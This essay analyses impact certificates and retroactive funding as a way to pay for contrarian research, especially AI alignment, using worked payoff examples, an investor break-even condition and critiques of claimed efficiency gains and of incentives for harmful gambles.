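# Impact certificates and retroactive funding as incentives for contrarian research

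## How paying for results after the fact works

Retroactive funding is payment for completed work, in an amount that depends on a judgment of its results. The usual alternative is the prospective grant, in which a funder reads a proposal and gives money in advance if the plan looks promising. A prize for solving a problem is an old and simple case of retroactive funding. Since the 2010s, people in philanthropy and cryptocurrency have proposed using it much more widely and combining it with a kind of financial market.

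An impact market depends on impact certificates, which are tradable claims on a share of whatever retroactive funding a project later receives. A researcher without savings can sell certificates to an investor, who pays the project's early costs. If the work turns out well, a retro funder (the philanthropist or organization that promised to pay for successful results) buys the certificates and the investor profits. Otherwise, the investor loses the money.

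Much of the interest comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity to wherever it does the most good. One of its main causes is AI alignment, which is research on making AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend. Alignment is a young field. A small number of funders have supplied much of its money, and its researchers disagree about which approaches have any chance of working. An idea that those funders dislike can go untested for years. Retroactive funding might allow such ideas to be tested, since somebody else pays for the early stage. But it might change very little, because the same funders, with the same opinions, would later decide who gets paid.

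### One project, three ways to pay

In *Impact Markets*, Scott Alexander (2022) argued for retroactive funding on the grounds that it is much easier to judge which projects worked than to predict which will. His examples were penicillin, which obviously worked, and flying cars, which obviously didn't. Alexander had run a grants programme that received 656 applications, of which he could fund 38. A grantmaker in that position has to predict which projects will work, often in fields he does not know, and a wrong guess wastes the donors' money. In an impact market, investors make those predictions with their own money, and the retro funder only has to work out which projects succeeded.

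A hypothetical project shows how retroactive funding shifts risk. A researcher wants to spend a year building a test that detects when a language model's internal activity encodes an answer that its output leaves out. The year will cost $100,000, including her salary. A foundation would pay $500,000 for a test that works.

Under a prospective grant, the foundation pays her $100,000 at the start. If the test works, the foundation gets something it values at $500,000. If it doesn't, the foundation loses its $100,000, but the researcher has still earned her salary. The foundation bears all the financial risk, which is why it reads proposals so carefully.

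With a plain prize, the foundation announces that it will pay $500,000 for a working test. The researcher lives on savings, pays for her own computing, and gives up a year's wages. If she succeeds, she ends up $400,000 ahead, but if she fails, she loses $100,000 and the foundation pays nothing. The prize therefore suits people who can afford to lose a year's income. Alexander expected that this version on its own would, at best, encourage a few people to do cheap things they might have done anyway. Owocki (2026), in *Retroactive Funding*, makes a similar complaint about cryptocurrency programmes that pay this way. Someone who works for six months before applying for payment risks not being paid for that work, which a well-funded team can manage but an independent contributor often can't.

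The impact certificate is meant to fix this. Suppose an investor gives the researcher $100,000 at the start for certificates covering 80% of any later payment, and she keeps the other 20%. If the test works, the foundation pays $500,000. The investor gets $400,000 of that, and the researcher gets $100,000 on top of the salary she has already received. If the test fails, the investor loses $100,000, while the researcher misses out only on the bonus.

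| Arrangement | At the start | If the test works and the foundation accepts it | If the project fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospective grant | Foundation pays $100,000 | Foundation pays nothing more | Foundation loses $100,000 |
| Plain prize | Researcher bears $100,000 in costs | Foundation pays the researcher $500,000; she clears $400,000 | Researcher loses $100,000 |
| Impact certificate with investor | Investor pays the researcher $100,000 for an 80% share | Foundation pays $500,000: the investor clears $300,000, the researcher gets a $100,000 bonus | Investor loses $100,000 |

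When the foundation pays afterwards, it pays five times the cost of the work because it pays only for successes. Someone else has to pay for the failures, and nobody will keep doing that unless the successes bring in enough to cover the losses.

The investor can also lose in a way the table leaves out, because the test might work without the foundation noticing or being convinced. The recognition probability is the chance that judges notice a success and accept it as one before the payment date. It depends heavily on visibility, meaning how easily a judge who did not follow the work can see what it achieved. A test that three laboratories have adopted is highly visible. If only a dozen specialists can assess a test's merits, its visibility is low, and the investor who backed it may lose the same $100,000 as if it had failed, even though it works. Recognition matters much less under a grant,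 because the researcher already has her money and keeps it even if nobody notices her success, though she may miss out on the reputation it could have earned her.

Retroactive funding also works as an incentive only if people believe the promise of payment. An award that comes as a surprise can't have persuaded its recipient to start the work. Optimism, a cryptocurrency organisation that has run the largest experiments of this kind, hoped for what it calls a flywheel, in which projects and investors put up money early because they expect payment later. Optimism's *RetroPGF2*, a review of its second round, reports that many recipients were surprised by their awards and rightly concludes that the flywheel had not yet taken shape.

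### Where the idea came from

In *Certificates of impact*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in November 2014, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a scheme in which anyone who does something good could issue a certificate for it. Altruists would then try to collect certificates for as much good as possible, instead of trying to do as much good as possible themselves. In his example, investors pay to develop a malaria vaccine, receive the certificate if it succeeds, and sell the certificate to a philanthropist who cares about malaria. The philanthropist should be willing to pay as much as he would, with hindsight, have paid to develop the vaccine himself.

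Christiano also applied the idea to research. A research group could employ people in return for certificates in their results, then sell the certificates to funders, who would no longer have to predict research output, which they are often poorly equipped to do. He was clear that hindsight does not make the valuation objective, and that each philanthropist judges separately what a certificate is worth, just as each would judge the work itself. In principle, this helps an unpopular researcher, because she needs to persuade only one buyer with money rather than her whole field. Christiano and Katja Grace, another researcher in the same circles, tried a small version in 2015.

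The proposal that drew the most money came from cryptocurrency. Optimism runs a network on top of Ethereum, the blockchain (a shared public ledger) that Vitalik Buterin co-founded. Such networks depend on free software, which earns its maintainers nothing from sales. In 2021 Optimism and Buterin proposed a way to fund this kind of work. As Andy Matuschak's note *Retroactive public goods funding* summarises it, people are often much surer in hindsight how valuable a project was, so a "Results Oracle", a body of judges with a budget, would commit to rewarding projects that had delivered value. The proposal did not settle how to pay the rewards. Experts might pick the most important projects and divide the money by a fixed table, or each project might have its own token through which the rewards would flow.

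Alexander credits Buterin with the idea of adding a price floor. The retro funder announces that it values a project at, say, $5 million and offers to buy any share at that valuation, so the holder of 10% can always sell for $500,000. This protects investors from a single dominant buyer who could otherwise push the price down by making them compete to sell.

Optimism held its first round within months. Its *RetroPGF Round 1* records that 24 badgeholders, the people entitled to vote on the awards, divided $1 million among 58 projects. Later awards came in OP, Optimism's own token, whose dollar value varies. Under Christiano's scheme, a single eccentric admirer could be enough to reward unpopular work, but where one body decides for everyone, a project has to persuade that body.

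By then, governments were already using a related scheme, the social impact bond. Its investors also pay first, but a contract sets the outcome measures and repayments in advance instead of leaving the amount to a later judgment.

### The details that decide who bears what

In a July 2022 essay, Alexander accepted the theory and asked what someone would have to build to put it into practice. Many of the design choices look like technical details, but several affect which projects find backers.

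One question is what the certificate conveys. In the original conception, the buyer can claim credit for the project's impact after the sale (Effective Altruism Forum, *Certificate of impact*). Alexander doubted that this could work, because credit is partly evidence about a person. Buying the certificate for a malaria cure does not make someone a brilliant biologist or earn them a chair at Harvard. A certificate that conveys only a claim to a share of the later money avoids this problem.

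Another question is how several small investors can fund a project together. If the researcher with the $100,000 project sells only $40,000 of certificates, she can't finish, and the people who bought them have wasted their money. Investors who foresee this may not buy. Alexander proposed using an assurance contract, as crowdfunding sites do, in which each investor commits to pay only if all of them together commit enough to cover the whole cost.

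Investors' returns also depend on how much money the retro funder commits. Suppose it commits $1 million and investors have bought $1 million of certificates across all projects. On average they break even, and the better judges of projects gain at the expense of the worse. If later investors buy another $9 million of certificates, the average investor gets back ten cents on the dollar, and even those who predicted the research correctly may lose money. Alexander would have preferred a funder large enough to buy every certificate that deserved it. But certificates would then depend on one funder, and they could lose value if it appointed a more cautious director or lost interest in the cause, even if nothing about the projects had changed. Having many funders would be best, though he described that more as a hoped-for end state than as a way to start a market.

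The retro funder also has to decide how much to pay for a result. It can publish a fixed tariff, such as $1,000 for every life saved. Investors like the certainty, but a tariff only works for results that can be counted, and Alexander pointed out that it would pull effort toward outcomes the funder had already thought of. At the other extreme, the funder can use its ordinary judgment without saying in advance how, which leaves investors guessing whether a success is worth $500,000 or $5 million. Alexander sketched a compromise for alignment research, in which the funder would pay $500,000 for an important insight comparable to certain named earlier ones and $100,000 for a minor one. He noted that even this could subtly discourage unusual work that doesn't resemble the examples. This is awkward for anyone who hopes retroactive funding will help such work, because investors want to know beforehand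 what will count as a success, and the more precisely the funder tells them, the more its present idea of success determines what gets done.

Alexander was most torn about who should get rich. He mentioned an excellent AI safety researcher on an ordinary six-figure salary whose work large foundations might value at $10 million a year. A successful impact market might force them to pay more than ten times as much for the same work. If founders aren't allowed to profit, the gain goes to whoever buys the certificates fastest. For example, if everyone knows that a $1 million project will produce $5 million in value, the first investor to buy collects most of the difference while contributing nothing that a grant wouldn't have.

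This last case suggests that impact markets could be most useful for projects about which informed people disagree. When every funder already likes a project, an investor adds little besides expense. He is worth paying when he knows, or believes, something that the funders don't.

### Hypercerts

Buyers of certificates need to know what they are buying and that nobody has sold it twice. Hypercerts are an attempt to record this. In a draft paper, the Hypercerts Foundation (2023) defined a hypercert as a digital token with six fields: who did the work, what the work was, when they did it, which of its effects the token covers, over what period, and what rights the owner has. For the invented project, the token would name the researcher, describe the test, give the dates of her year, and state that owners have a right to any retrospective reward. She could split it and sell 80%. No two hypercerts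 may overlap in what they cover. An owner can retire a hypercert to show that he is the final buyer, after which nobody can trade it.

The six fields omit the size of the impact by design. The draft gives the example of a hypercert for protecting 200 trees. The owner may claim that the trees removed five tons of carbon dioxide, while an independent auditor may find that some were sick and estimate four tons. Both evaluations attach to the same record, and a funder can choose which to believe.

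The current Hypercerts documentation describes structured records of who did what, when, where and with what evidence. The Hypercerts project now keeps these records on the AT Protocol, an open system originally designed for social applications. A hypercert can establish which researcher built a test, in what year, and which investor owns most of the claim, but someone still has to judge whether the test was worth building.

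### Two ways for research to be unpopular

Contrarian research here means work that most funders and established researchers in a field rate as unpromising when it is proposed. Experts are probably right to dismiss most of these ideas, and a funding system that backed them all would waste a lot of money. The hope is only that the occasional idea experts have misjudged can find support.

Experts can rate a project as unpromising for different reasons, though, and retroactive funding affects these cases differently. Owocki's list of questions facing anyone who funds in advance includes whether the technology will work and whether the research will matter. An expert can be confident about either one and doubtful about the other.

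Suppose the foundation's staff want a test for withheld answers but doubt that anyone can build one, because they think a model's internal activity is far too tangled. In this case, waiting to pay for results works as its advocates say. If the researcher produces a test, the staff can try it on a model whose withheld answers they already know. An investor who thinks the staff are too pessimistic can bet on the researcher's success, with a clear way to settle the bet.

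Now suppose instead that the staff expect her to succeed but think it would make no difference. Perhaps they believe that future systems will work so differently that the test won't apply, or that withheld answers are not the real danger. A year later she returns with exactly what she promised, and they have no more reason to pay for it than they had before. Her investor needed the foundation to change its mind about what is important before the payment date. That could happen if, for example, a model caused harm by withholding an answer and the test suddenly looked relevant. But the investor is then betting on events and other people's opinions, which have little to do with her skill.

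In alignment, the two doubts are often hard to separate. Whether a piece of theory has "worked" may depend on whether it applies to real systems, which is itself disputed. Alexander pointed out that preventive work is hard to judge, because if lobbying stops a future pandemic, the evidence of success is that no pandemic happens. Good alignment research may have the same problem, since its greatest success would be preventing a disaster. The essay *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding* states that judging projects afterwards reduces uncertainty but doesn't solve the problem of measuring what they achieved.

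### Two hypotheses

The optimistic hypothesis is that later payment frees researchers from prior consensus. The Hypercerts Foundation argues that work with a large possible upside and high uncertainty often goes overlooked because grants cover only its costs. Such a grant pays the same for a breakthrough as for competent work with disappointing results, so nobody has a financial reason to prefer the riskier project. If payment rises with the value of the result, both the researcher and her early backers have such a reason. She also needs only one investor who disagrees with the field, rather than a committee's approval at the outset, provided that the result is later clear enough to convince a retro funder.

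The rival hypothesis is that retroactive funding mainly rewards visible work. Judges have limited time and look first at projects they have heard of. Investors know this, so those who want their money back will choose projects that the judges are likely to notice and like. The judges' tastes would then influence which projects get funded at the start, as the grant committee's tastes used to. Owocki, who is broadly an enthusiast and was writing for Gitcoin, a maker of software for such funding rounds, warns that judges can easily slip from asking "did this work?" to asking "do I recognize this project?" He cites the second retroactive round of Filecoin, a data-storage network, in which 92% of the money went to returning applicants. The figure proves little on its own, since those applicants may have gone on doing the best work and newcomers may have had less to show, but it is what one would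 expect if familiarity were deciding the awards.

To tell the hypotheses apart, we would need to know whether projects that grantmakers had turned down found investors, whether judges later paid for them, and whether anyone chose a less popular line of work because payment might follow. A long list of rewarded successes would not be enough, because both hypotheses predict one. Each may well be right about different research. Outsiders can easily recognize the success of a working test that experts had called impossible, but they would struggle to see the value of a theoretical result that matters only if the field has misunderstood its own problem. The insiders who can see its value are also the people whose views it contradicts.

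## When later payment makes an unpopular project worth funding

Most proposals for impact markets don't specify how much a retro funder will pay for a success. Alexander's *Apply For An ACX Grant (2024)* gives a rule for one such market. His blog, Astral Codex Ten, runs a programme of small grants called ACX Grants. In the 2024 round, applicants he turned down could offer their projects to investors through Manifund, a charity that runs a funding platform. The price set by the rule determines whether an investor gains by backing a project that a grantmaker doubted.

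### The price of a success

Under the ACX rule, a retro funder starts from the grant it would have made in advance, G, and divides it by the chance of success it would have assigned at the time, p. Alexander's example is a conference on AI safety. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce risks from AI and other possible catastrophes, would give the organisers $20,000 and thinks the conference has a 50% chance of going well. An investor pays instead, the conference goes well, and the fund buys the certificate for $40,000. (Alexander's wording has the funder multiplying by a probability, but his example divides.)

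If the fund would pay $20,000 for an even chance of a good conference, and a bad one is worth nothing, it must value a good one at $40,000 or more. Ten such grants would cost $200,000 and produce about five good conferences. Buying five certificates at $40,000 each would cost the same. So a funder whose estimates are accurate on average spends no more under this rule than it would on grants.

The less likely a funder thought a project was to succeed, the more it pays if the project works. A funder that gave an idea a 5% chance, for example, owes twenty times the grant. This is the strongest reason to think that later payment could help contrarian research.

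But a funder who thought a project hopeless would usually have made no grant, and dividing zero by p still gives zero. It makes most sense to read G as the most the funder would have paid for the gamble, even if that is less than the project costs. If the funder values a success at V, then G = pV, and dividing by p gives V, so the funder pays what the success is worth to it. Dividing the project's cost by p instead would leave the funder owing a very large sum for any pointless feat it had considered unlikely, and researchers would gain by writing proposals that looked hopeless.

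The funder also has to remember p accurately. People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how likely they had thought it was, and this error saves the funder money. If it gave a project a 5% chance but later recalls 20%, the payment falls by three quarters. Alexander acknowledged that investors had to trust funders to make good estimates and report their true values. A funder could reduce this doubt by writing down its estimate when it rejects the proposal. One reviewer of Alexander's earlier essay, *Impact Markets*, suggested that retro funders publish what they would have paid for each of a list of past grants.

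An example in that essay also shows how generous the ACX rule is. In it, many malaria charities want $1 million each, and a quarter of them will succeed. A funder choosing among them spends $4 million per success, while an investor who picks winners half the time spends $2 million. Any price between those figures leaves both better off. The ACX rule sets the price at $1 million divided by 0.25, or $4 million, so the investor keeps the whole gain from his better judgment. That should help attract investors to neglected projects, but funders may not stick to the rule. Some potential retro funders told Alexander that they might respond to excessive profits by paying less.

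### What an investor has to believe

The ACX rule sets the price but doesn't specify when an investor should accept it. The derivation below is original and builds on Alexander's rule.

An investor pays the project's cost, c, today. He believes that it will succeed with probability q. If it does, he receives G/p, but only with the recognition probability, R. Because the money arrives T years later, he multiplies it by e^(−rT), where r is the annual rate he could earn elsewhere. The payment he can expect is therefore worth this much today:

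q × R × (G/p) × e^(−rT)

He should invest if this is at least c, which rearranges to:

(q/p) × R × e^(−rT) × G ≥ c

The ratio q/p is the investor's estimate of the probability of success divided by the funder's. Uncertainty about whether a success will be recognized and delay in payment both reduce the advantage of a higher estimate. The condition assumes that the investor buys the whole certificate, gets nothing if the project fails, and cares only about his average return.

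Two hypothetical projects each cost $100,000. For each, the funder would have paid exactly the cost in advance (G = c), and the investor could earn 10% a year elsewhere (r = 0.1).

| | Contrarian project | Conventional project |
|---|---|---|
| Funder's estimate of success (p) | 5% | 50% |
| Investor's estimate of success (q) | 20% | 60% |
| Recognition probability (R) | 30% | 95% |
| Delay before payment (T) | 3 years | 1 year |
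| Payment for a recognized success | $2,000,000 | $200,000 |
| Investor's chance of being paid (q × R) | 6% | 57% |
| Value today of the expected payment | about $89,000 | about $103,000 |
| Value divided by cost | 0.89 | 1.03 |

The investor backs the conventional project, not the contrarian one, even though he thinks the funder has underestimated the contrarian project fourfold and the payment for it is ten times as large. He would invest in the contrarian project if its probability of recognition rose above about 34%. If that probability were 95%, as it is for the conventional project, the contrarian project would be worth 2.8 times its cost and would easily be the better investment.

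These numbers are only illustrative, and the contrarian project fails by a small margin. It would pass if the money arrived in less than 22 months, or if the investor put its chances at 23%. A more robust way to compare the projects is by how much more optimistic than the funder an investor must be. When G = c, the investor must think success at least e^(rT)/R times as likely as the funder does. That ratio is 1.16 for the conventional project and 4.5 for the contrarian one. The contrarian ratio is higher because judges will probably miss the project's success, and will take longer to pay for it even if they recognize it.

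Large disagreements are possible only about projects that the funder considers unlikely to succeed. If the funder gives a project a 50% chance, nobody can think it more than twice as likely to succeed. *Chaining Retroactive Funders*, an essay from a team that was building an impact market, illustrates this with two $1 million projects. In one, the funder gives a charity with an excellent record a 99% chance of success, and an investor gives it 99.5%. They make no deal, because the funder will pay only about $10,000 above the cost to avoid so small a risk, while the investor wants at least $100,000 for tying up his money for a year. In the other, the funder gives a charity with no record a 10% chance, and the investor gives it 20%. The funder will pay up to $10 million for a success, so the investor can expect to double his money.

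*Chaining Retroactive Funders* also gives its own condition for investing. The ratio of the two probabilities, multiplied by the ratio of the funder's costs to the investor's, must exceed the return on an ordinary investment. The ratio of costs matters because an investor who already knows a researcher can skip most of the checking that a foundation would do. This could help someone who lives far from the main funders and is better at research than at networking. But the condition assumes that every success gets paid. It has no term for whether a success is recognized, which is what makes the contrarian project in the table a bad investment.

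The worked cases also favor the contrarian project by assuming that the funder would have paid its full cost. A funder that rejects a proposal on its merits presumably values the gamble at less. If it would have paid only half the cost, the investor's return also halves, and the recognition probability has to reach about two thirds. The conventional project's weakness is that the researcher could keep only about 3% of the certificate before the investor lost interest.

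### How long to wait

A retro funder could raise the recognition probability by waiting longer before it judges. According to the same essay, one to three years into the life of a typical scientific paper, it is fairly clear whether the authors finished it and whether anyone read it. Most of its impact is clear after about ten years, and experts have more or less stopped revising their opinion of it after fifteen.

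Waiting costs the investor a lot, though. If the funder in the contrarian case judged after ten years instead of three, the investor would need a recognition probability of 0.68 instead of 0.34 to break even. So waiting a decade helps only if it more than doubles the chance that judges recognize the success. It might do so for a result that the field first ignores and later adopts. But a funder that wants to attract investors soon has good reason to pay when a paper comes out and people are talking about it, which favours work that makes an early impression.

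*Chaining Retroactive Funders* treats delay as less of a problem. It estimates that a specialist with twice the funder's 10% success rate, who could earn 30% a year elsewhere, would tolerate a wait of eight or nine years. This looks like a mistake, because the calculation compares the profit from one success with the growth of a single investment, and a specialist who succeeds one time in five has to pay for five projects to get that success. Across all five, he doubles his money, which he could do elsewhere in just over two and a half years.

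One way around the problem is to pay for progress. When someone asked how the ACX funders would treat projects still uncertain after about a year, a reply in the forum thread *invest in acx grants projects* quoted Alexander's rule again. His example covers only a finished success, but the same logic applies to unfinished work. If the funder first gave a project a 5% chance of success and a year later gives it 10%, the certificate is worth twice the original grant. The investor can then sell before the final result, as long as the first year has made the funder less sceptical.

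### Caps, risk and missing investors

Suppose a retro funder decides never to pay more than five times what a project cost. The conventional certificate sells for twice the cost, so the limit doesn't affect it. The contrarian certificate's price drops from $2 million to $500,000, which would make it a bad investment even if recognition were certain.

A funder can run into such a limit without choosing one. Alexander had about $320,000 for the whole 2024 round, and the following year's round was to be one of the buyers of certificates. If a $20,000 project that he had given a 5% chance succeeded, the funding rule would entitle it to $400,000, more than a fund the size of the 2024 round could pay.

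Basing the payment on costs is worse still. If the funder reimburses the cost of a success plus 20%, the investor needs an 83% chance of being paid to break even, before allowing for any delay. Both projects in the table have a far lower chance. Network Goods' *Motivation*, which argues for new ways to fund public goods, says that grants covering only costs neglect work with high uncertainty and a large possible upside, and that bounties for reaching milestones leave small contributors exposed to the risk.

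The investor's attitude to risk also matters. If the contrarian project's recognition probability were raised to 50%, its expected payment would be almost one and a half times its cost, but the investor would still have a 90% chance of losing everything. If he backed ten such projects, there would be a 35% chance that none of them paid. With twenty, at a cost of $2 million, that chance would be 12%, whereas five projects like the conventional one would be enough to bring it below 2%. *Chaining Retroactive Funders* accepts that its investors have to be fairly indifferent to risk or make many investments, and suggests that an altruistic investor could regard the shortfall as a donation. Diversifying also works less well than these figures imply if one small group of judges decides on every project, since judges prejudiced against one could easily be prejudiced against them all.

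All of this requires an investor. A researcher with no savings can't pay her rent with the prospect of $2 million in three years. However confident she is, someone with money has to find the project, study it and share her estimate of its chances. Small projects rarely justify that effort. At $20,000, which Alexander gave as a plausible average grant, the conventional investment yields an expected gain of about $630, less than the cost of a few days' careful reading. *What happened to impact markets?*, a retrospective by a co-founder of Manifund, concludes that impact markets weren't worth the complication at small scales, because people with the judgment of a good start-up investor are scarce and coordinating everyone is expensive.

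### Doubts that a success can settle

The condition also makes precise why disagreement over a project's chances differs from disagreement over its importance. If the payment is V, the value the funder places on a success, then the investor needs:

q × R × e^(−rT) × V ≥ c

The funder's original estimate of the project's chance of success doesn't affect what it pays. Whether it thought the chance was one in twenty or one in a thousand, it pays V for the finished result. Upfront funding depends on the investor's estimate instead, so an impact market can fund a project that a pessimistic grantmaker would have rejected.

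Retroactive payment still depends on V, the funder's opinion of what success is worth. In the earlier example of the $100,000 test for withheld answers, the funder might be 90% sure that the researcher will succeed but think a working test would be worth only $50,000. It would pay at most $45,000 in advance, so it refuses to fund the work. If she succeeds, it pays $50,000. An investor who had put up the $100,000 would lose half of it, even if he had been certain of her success and was paid the next day.

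He can still hope for a different buyer. Alexander listed four potential retro funders: the next round of ACX Grants, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, with which he was still negotiating. But these funders come from overlapping circles. *Impact Markets* notes that effective altruism is so tightly knit that its funders might settle on prices that felt collusive even if nobody had colluded. Alignment had even fewer likely buyers. Alexander was reluctant to fund AI safety himself, because he found it hard to judge and had potential conflicts of interest, and he expected AI safety proposals to be more likely than others to end up on the impact market. Those proposals would depend mostly on funders that specialize in AI safety, which are also the most likely to have firm views about what matters in the field.

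### Manso's theory of innovation

A researcher whose project gets funded may still not do anything adventurous with the money. Economists have studied this problem in companies. In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) worked out how an employer should pay someone it wants to try new methods. He found that the best scheme tolerates or even rewards early failure, and pays for long-term success.

His model is a kind of bandit problem, in which someone chooses repeatedly between a familiar option with known results and an untried one that they can learn about only by using it. New methods usually go badly at first, so an employee whose pay depends on early results will stick with what already works. If she isn't penalized for early failure and is paid well for later success, she has reason to experiment, drop what doesn't work and exploit what does. Manso also considers commitment to a long-term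 pay plan, job security and timely feedback essential. For company managers, he translates this into share options that they can't cash in for years, new terms for those options if the share price falls, generous severance pay and protection against dismissal. Ederer and Manso later found support for the theory in a laboratory experiment.

Retroactive funding rewards late success, provided that the payment date is late enough and judges recognize the result. A plain prize does not protect the researcher from early failure, whereas an impact certificate passes the loss to the investor. But that protection may last for only one project. The investor has no obligation to fund the researcher's next attempt, and the failure may deter other investors, so the researcher still lacks what Manso calls job security.

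Commitment is another weak point. The ACX funders had expressed interest in buying certificates but had not made a binding promise. The researcher can get feedback if investors trade certificates during the project, because price changes reflect what informed people think of her progress. A review after one year also gives feedback, but if it is the only payment date, an early failure is final, which pushes her back towards familiar methods. A grant that paid a researcher for ten years regardless of early results would satisfy more of Manso's conditions than most impact markets do, though it would need a funder willing to choose her at the outset.

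### Claims of enormous efficiency

In 2022, people building impact markets estimated that retroactive funding was between 60 and 11,000 times as efficient as grants, with a median of 500. If they were right, the difficulties above would be trivial by comparison, so the reasoning behind these estimates is worth examining.

Retroactive funding doesn't save a funder the cost of failures if the funder has to repay investors for them. *Chaining Retroactive Funders* takes a funder whose grants succeed one time in ten and says that retroactive funding saves it the cost of the other nine. It also says that investors can hope for around ten times their money on a success, but that return would have to come from the same money the funder is supposed to save. At $1 million per project, the funder used to spend $10 million to get one success. If it now pays investors $10 million for that success, it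 has saved nothing on grants. If it pays them $1 million, they have lost $9 million and won't come back. Any savings have to come from elsewhere, such as investors who choose better or staff who read fewer proposals. In Alexander's malaria example, an investor with twice the funder's success rate cuts the cost of a success from $4 million to $2 million, which is a valuable gain.

The larger figures come from multiplying such factors. One breakdown gave retro funders a five- to tenfold saving from avoiding failures, a twofold saving in staff time and a factor of 1.5 for investing later. It also included a factor of up to 20, marked with a question mark, for keeping a foundation's reserves in certificates instead of ordinary shares. The product ranges from 15 to 600, and its two largest factors are the savings from avoiding failures, which are double-counted, and the factor for reserves, which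 the breakdown itself marked as uncertain.

An organiser of an impact market described a similar calculation in the discussion under *retroactive funding impact quantification and maximization*, an essay by the forum user brb243 (2022). The multipliers included ten times as much early funding, a tenfold improvement in how it is spent and tenfold economies of scale, which alone give a factor of a thousand. The organiser assumed that retro funders would put all their savings back into retroactive funding and research on priorities, and that talented entrepreneurs would start charities if they could get at least somewhat rich. The organiser also counted on attracting investors who would otherwise have funded ordinary businesses.

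The same organiser doubted the result, because multiplying so many factors ignored bottlenecks and seemed much too likely to give an answer that was too high. This worry is sound, since the product falls from 1,000 to 27 if each of the three tenfold factors is really threefold. The factors also depend on one another, since ten times the money can't buy ten times the research if only twice as many people can do it. The organiser eventually preferred the much simpler test of comparing how often investors and existing grantmakers pick successful projects. On that measure, an investor who is twice as good as the funder easily exceeds the 1.16 needed for the conventional project above, but falls far short of the 4.5 needed for the contrarian one. Impact markets could therefore make philanthropy noticeably more efficient without improving the prospects of unpopular research.

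### Paying for work that would have happened anyway

Efficiency also depends on how much of the money changes what people do. A commenter on *What happened to impact markets?* objected that most of the work receiving retroactive funding would have happened without it. This problem is inherent in paying late, because by the time a retro funder looks at a project, somebody has already found a way to carry it out. If four out of five successful conferences would have happened anyway, a fund that pays $40,000 for each is spending $200,000 per additional conference. *Impact Markets* concedes that a funder who tries to build trust by first handing out surprise prizes will spend a lot on projects that didn't need them.

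brb243's essay offers a way to account for this. From the good that a project does, subtract the good that the people who took the risk would otherwise have done, and then the good that the retro funder could have done with its money. The definition is reasonable but hard to apply, as the organiser who replied to it admitted. People may not know what they would have done instead, and those selling certificates have a financial reason to exaggerate the difference that the prospect of payment made. A proper experiment would probably need hundreds of participants.

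That organiser's own competition dealt with the objection by suggesting topics so specific that an entrant would almost certainly not have chosen them otherwise, so any essay on one of them was probably a response to the competition. But this method has the funder decide what people work on, which doesn't help someone whose idea the funder dislikes.

The commenter on the Manifund retrospective proposed other remedies: limiting the market to a small group such as graduates of one fellowship, giving the best-performing grantees extra money to use as they like, or paying generously for large amounts of finished work when a project looked valuable enough. The retrospective's author found all three reasonable, but replied that limiting the group would eventually turn the market into an ordinary prize, and hoped instead for a single system that could reward good work in any cause. Giving more to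 strong grantees captured many of the benefits, the author thought, though ideally their early backers would be repaid too. Manifund would gladly help with large retroactive payments but had little money of its own to make them. The author didn't dispute that much of the money would go to work that would have happened anyway. Somebody has also already chosen to support a fellowship's graduates or a foundation's best grantees.

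The ACX design answers this objection better, though only partly. Projects reached the market only after Alexander had declined to give them a grant, so his programme wasn't going to fund them. Certificates are also sold before the work starts, which leaves a record that an investor put money in while the outcome was uncertain. Neither fact proves that the project needed the investor's money, since another foundation might have funded it or the researcher might have done the work in her spare time. A market's organisers could ask her to declare that she wouldn't do the work without the prospect of payment, but they would have to take her word for it. The objection is much weaker when every likely funder has refused a project and the researcher can't afford to do it alone, though investors also have the most trouble selling certificates for those projects.

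## Why rewarding only successes can pay for harmful gambles

Some failed projects do harm beyond losing their investors' money. A drug can have terrible side effects, and a clumsy campaign can turn people against its cause. Effective Altruism Forum users Ofer and Owen Cotton-Barratt (2022) argued in *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* that impact markets could fund such projects even if everyone expected them to do more harm than good.

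The argument starts from the fact that a certificate can't be worth less than nothing. If a project does good, the investor sells his certificate. If it achieves nothing, the certificate is worthless. The same is true if it causes a disaster, because nobody can make him pay for the damage. An investor who cares only about money will therefore treat a disaster like a harmless failure.

Suppose a project costs $30,000 and has an even chance of doing good worth $100,000 or harm worth $300,000. On average it leaves the world $100,000 worse off, before counting its cost. But if a retroactive funder pays the full value of a success, the certificate has an even chance of selling for $100,000 and is worth $50,000 on average. An investor who covers the project's cost in exchange for the certificate can therefore expect a profit of $20,000.

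| Project | Possible results | Average effect on the world | Average payment to the investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe project | Certain benefit of $40,000 | +$40,000 | $40,000 |
| Harmful gamble | Even chance of $100,000 benefit or $300,000 harm | −$100,000 | $50,000 |
| More harmful gamble | Even chance of $100,000 benefit or $3 million harm | −$1,450,000 | $50,000 |

If all three cost the same, the investor earns more from either gamble than from the safe project and has no financial reason to prefer the less harmful gamble. Alexander's example in *Impact Markets* is more extreme. A $1 million malaria project does $5 million of good but has a one-in-four chance of giving people cancer, which would do $100 million of harm. On average it does $20 million more harm than good, yet an investor can expect to get back $3.75 million. Dawn Drescher, who was helping to build an impact market, called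 the problem a "distribution mismatch" because the investor's possible profits don't match the project's possible effects.

### Why resale makes it worse

When there is only one retro funder, the investor has to convince them. If anyone can become a retro funder and owners can resell certificates freely, the investor needs only one willing buyer eventually. Suppose twenty funders look at a gamble that happened to go well, and each has a 5% chance of mistaking it for a sound project. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will want to buy, and the others can't lower the price by refusing.

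In the discussion under the post, Ofer asked readers to imagine that everyone in effective altruism thought founding OpenAI was harmful on balance. OpenAI's certificates would still have been worth about $100 million if investors had seen a 10% chance that some future funder would pay $1 billion for them. Early investors can also resell their certificates at a profit before any damage appears. And if people can sell certificates for recruiting new retro funders, they can profit by recruiting careless ones.

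### Why alignment research is a plausible case

Ofer and Cotton-Barratt worried most about work on catastrophic risks from technology and about efforts to expand effective altruism. They listed dangerous machine learning experiments, fiercer competition among AI laboratories, and writing that draws attention to dangerous information. Alignment research can contribute to these problems if it also makes AI systems more capable.

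A company could use the hypothetical test for withheld answers to find knowledge that a model has but doesn't express, then train the model to use that knowledge. The model would become more capable, perhaps before anyone knew how to control it. A retroactive funder might see that three laboratories had adopted the test, count this as a success and pay more for the certificate, without noticing that the adoption had also left less time for safety research.

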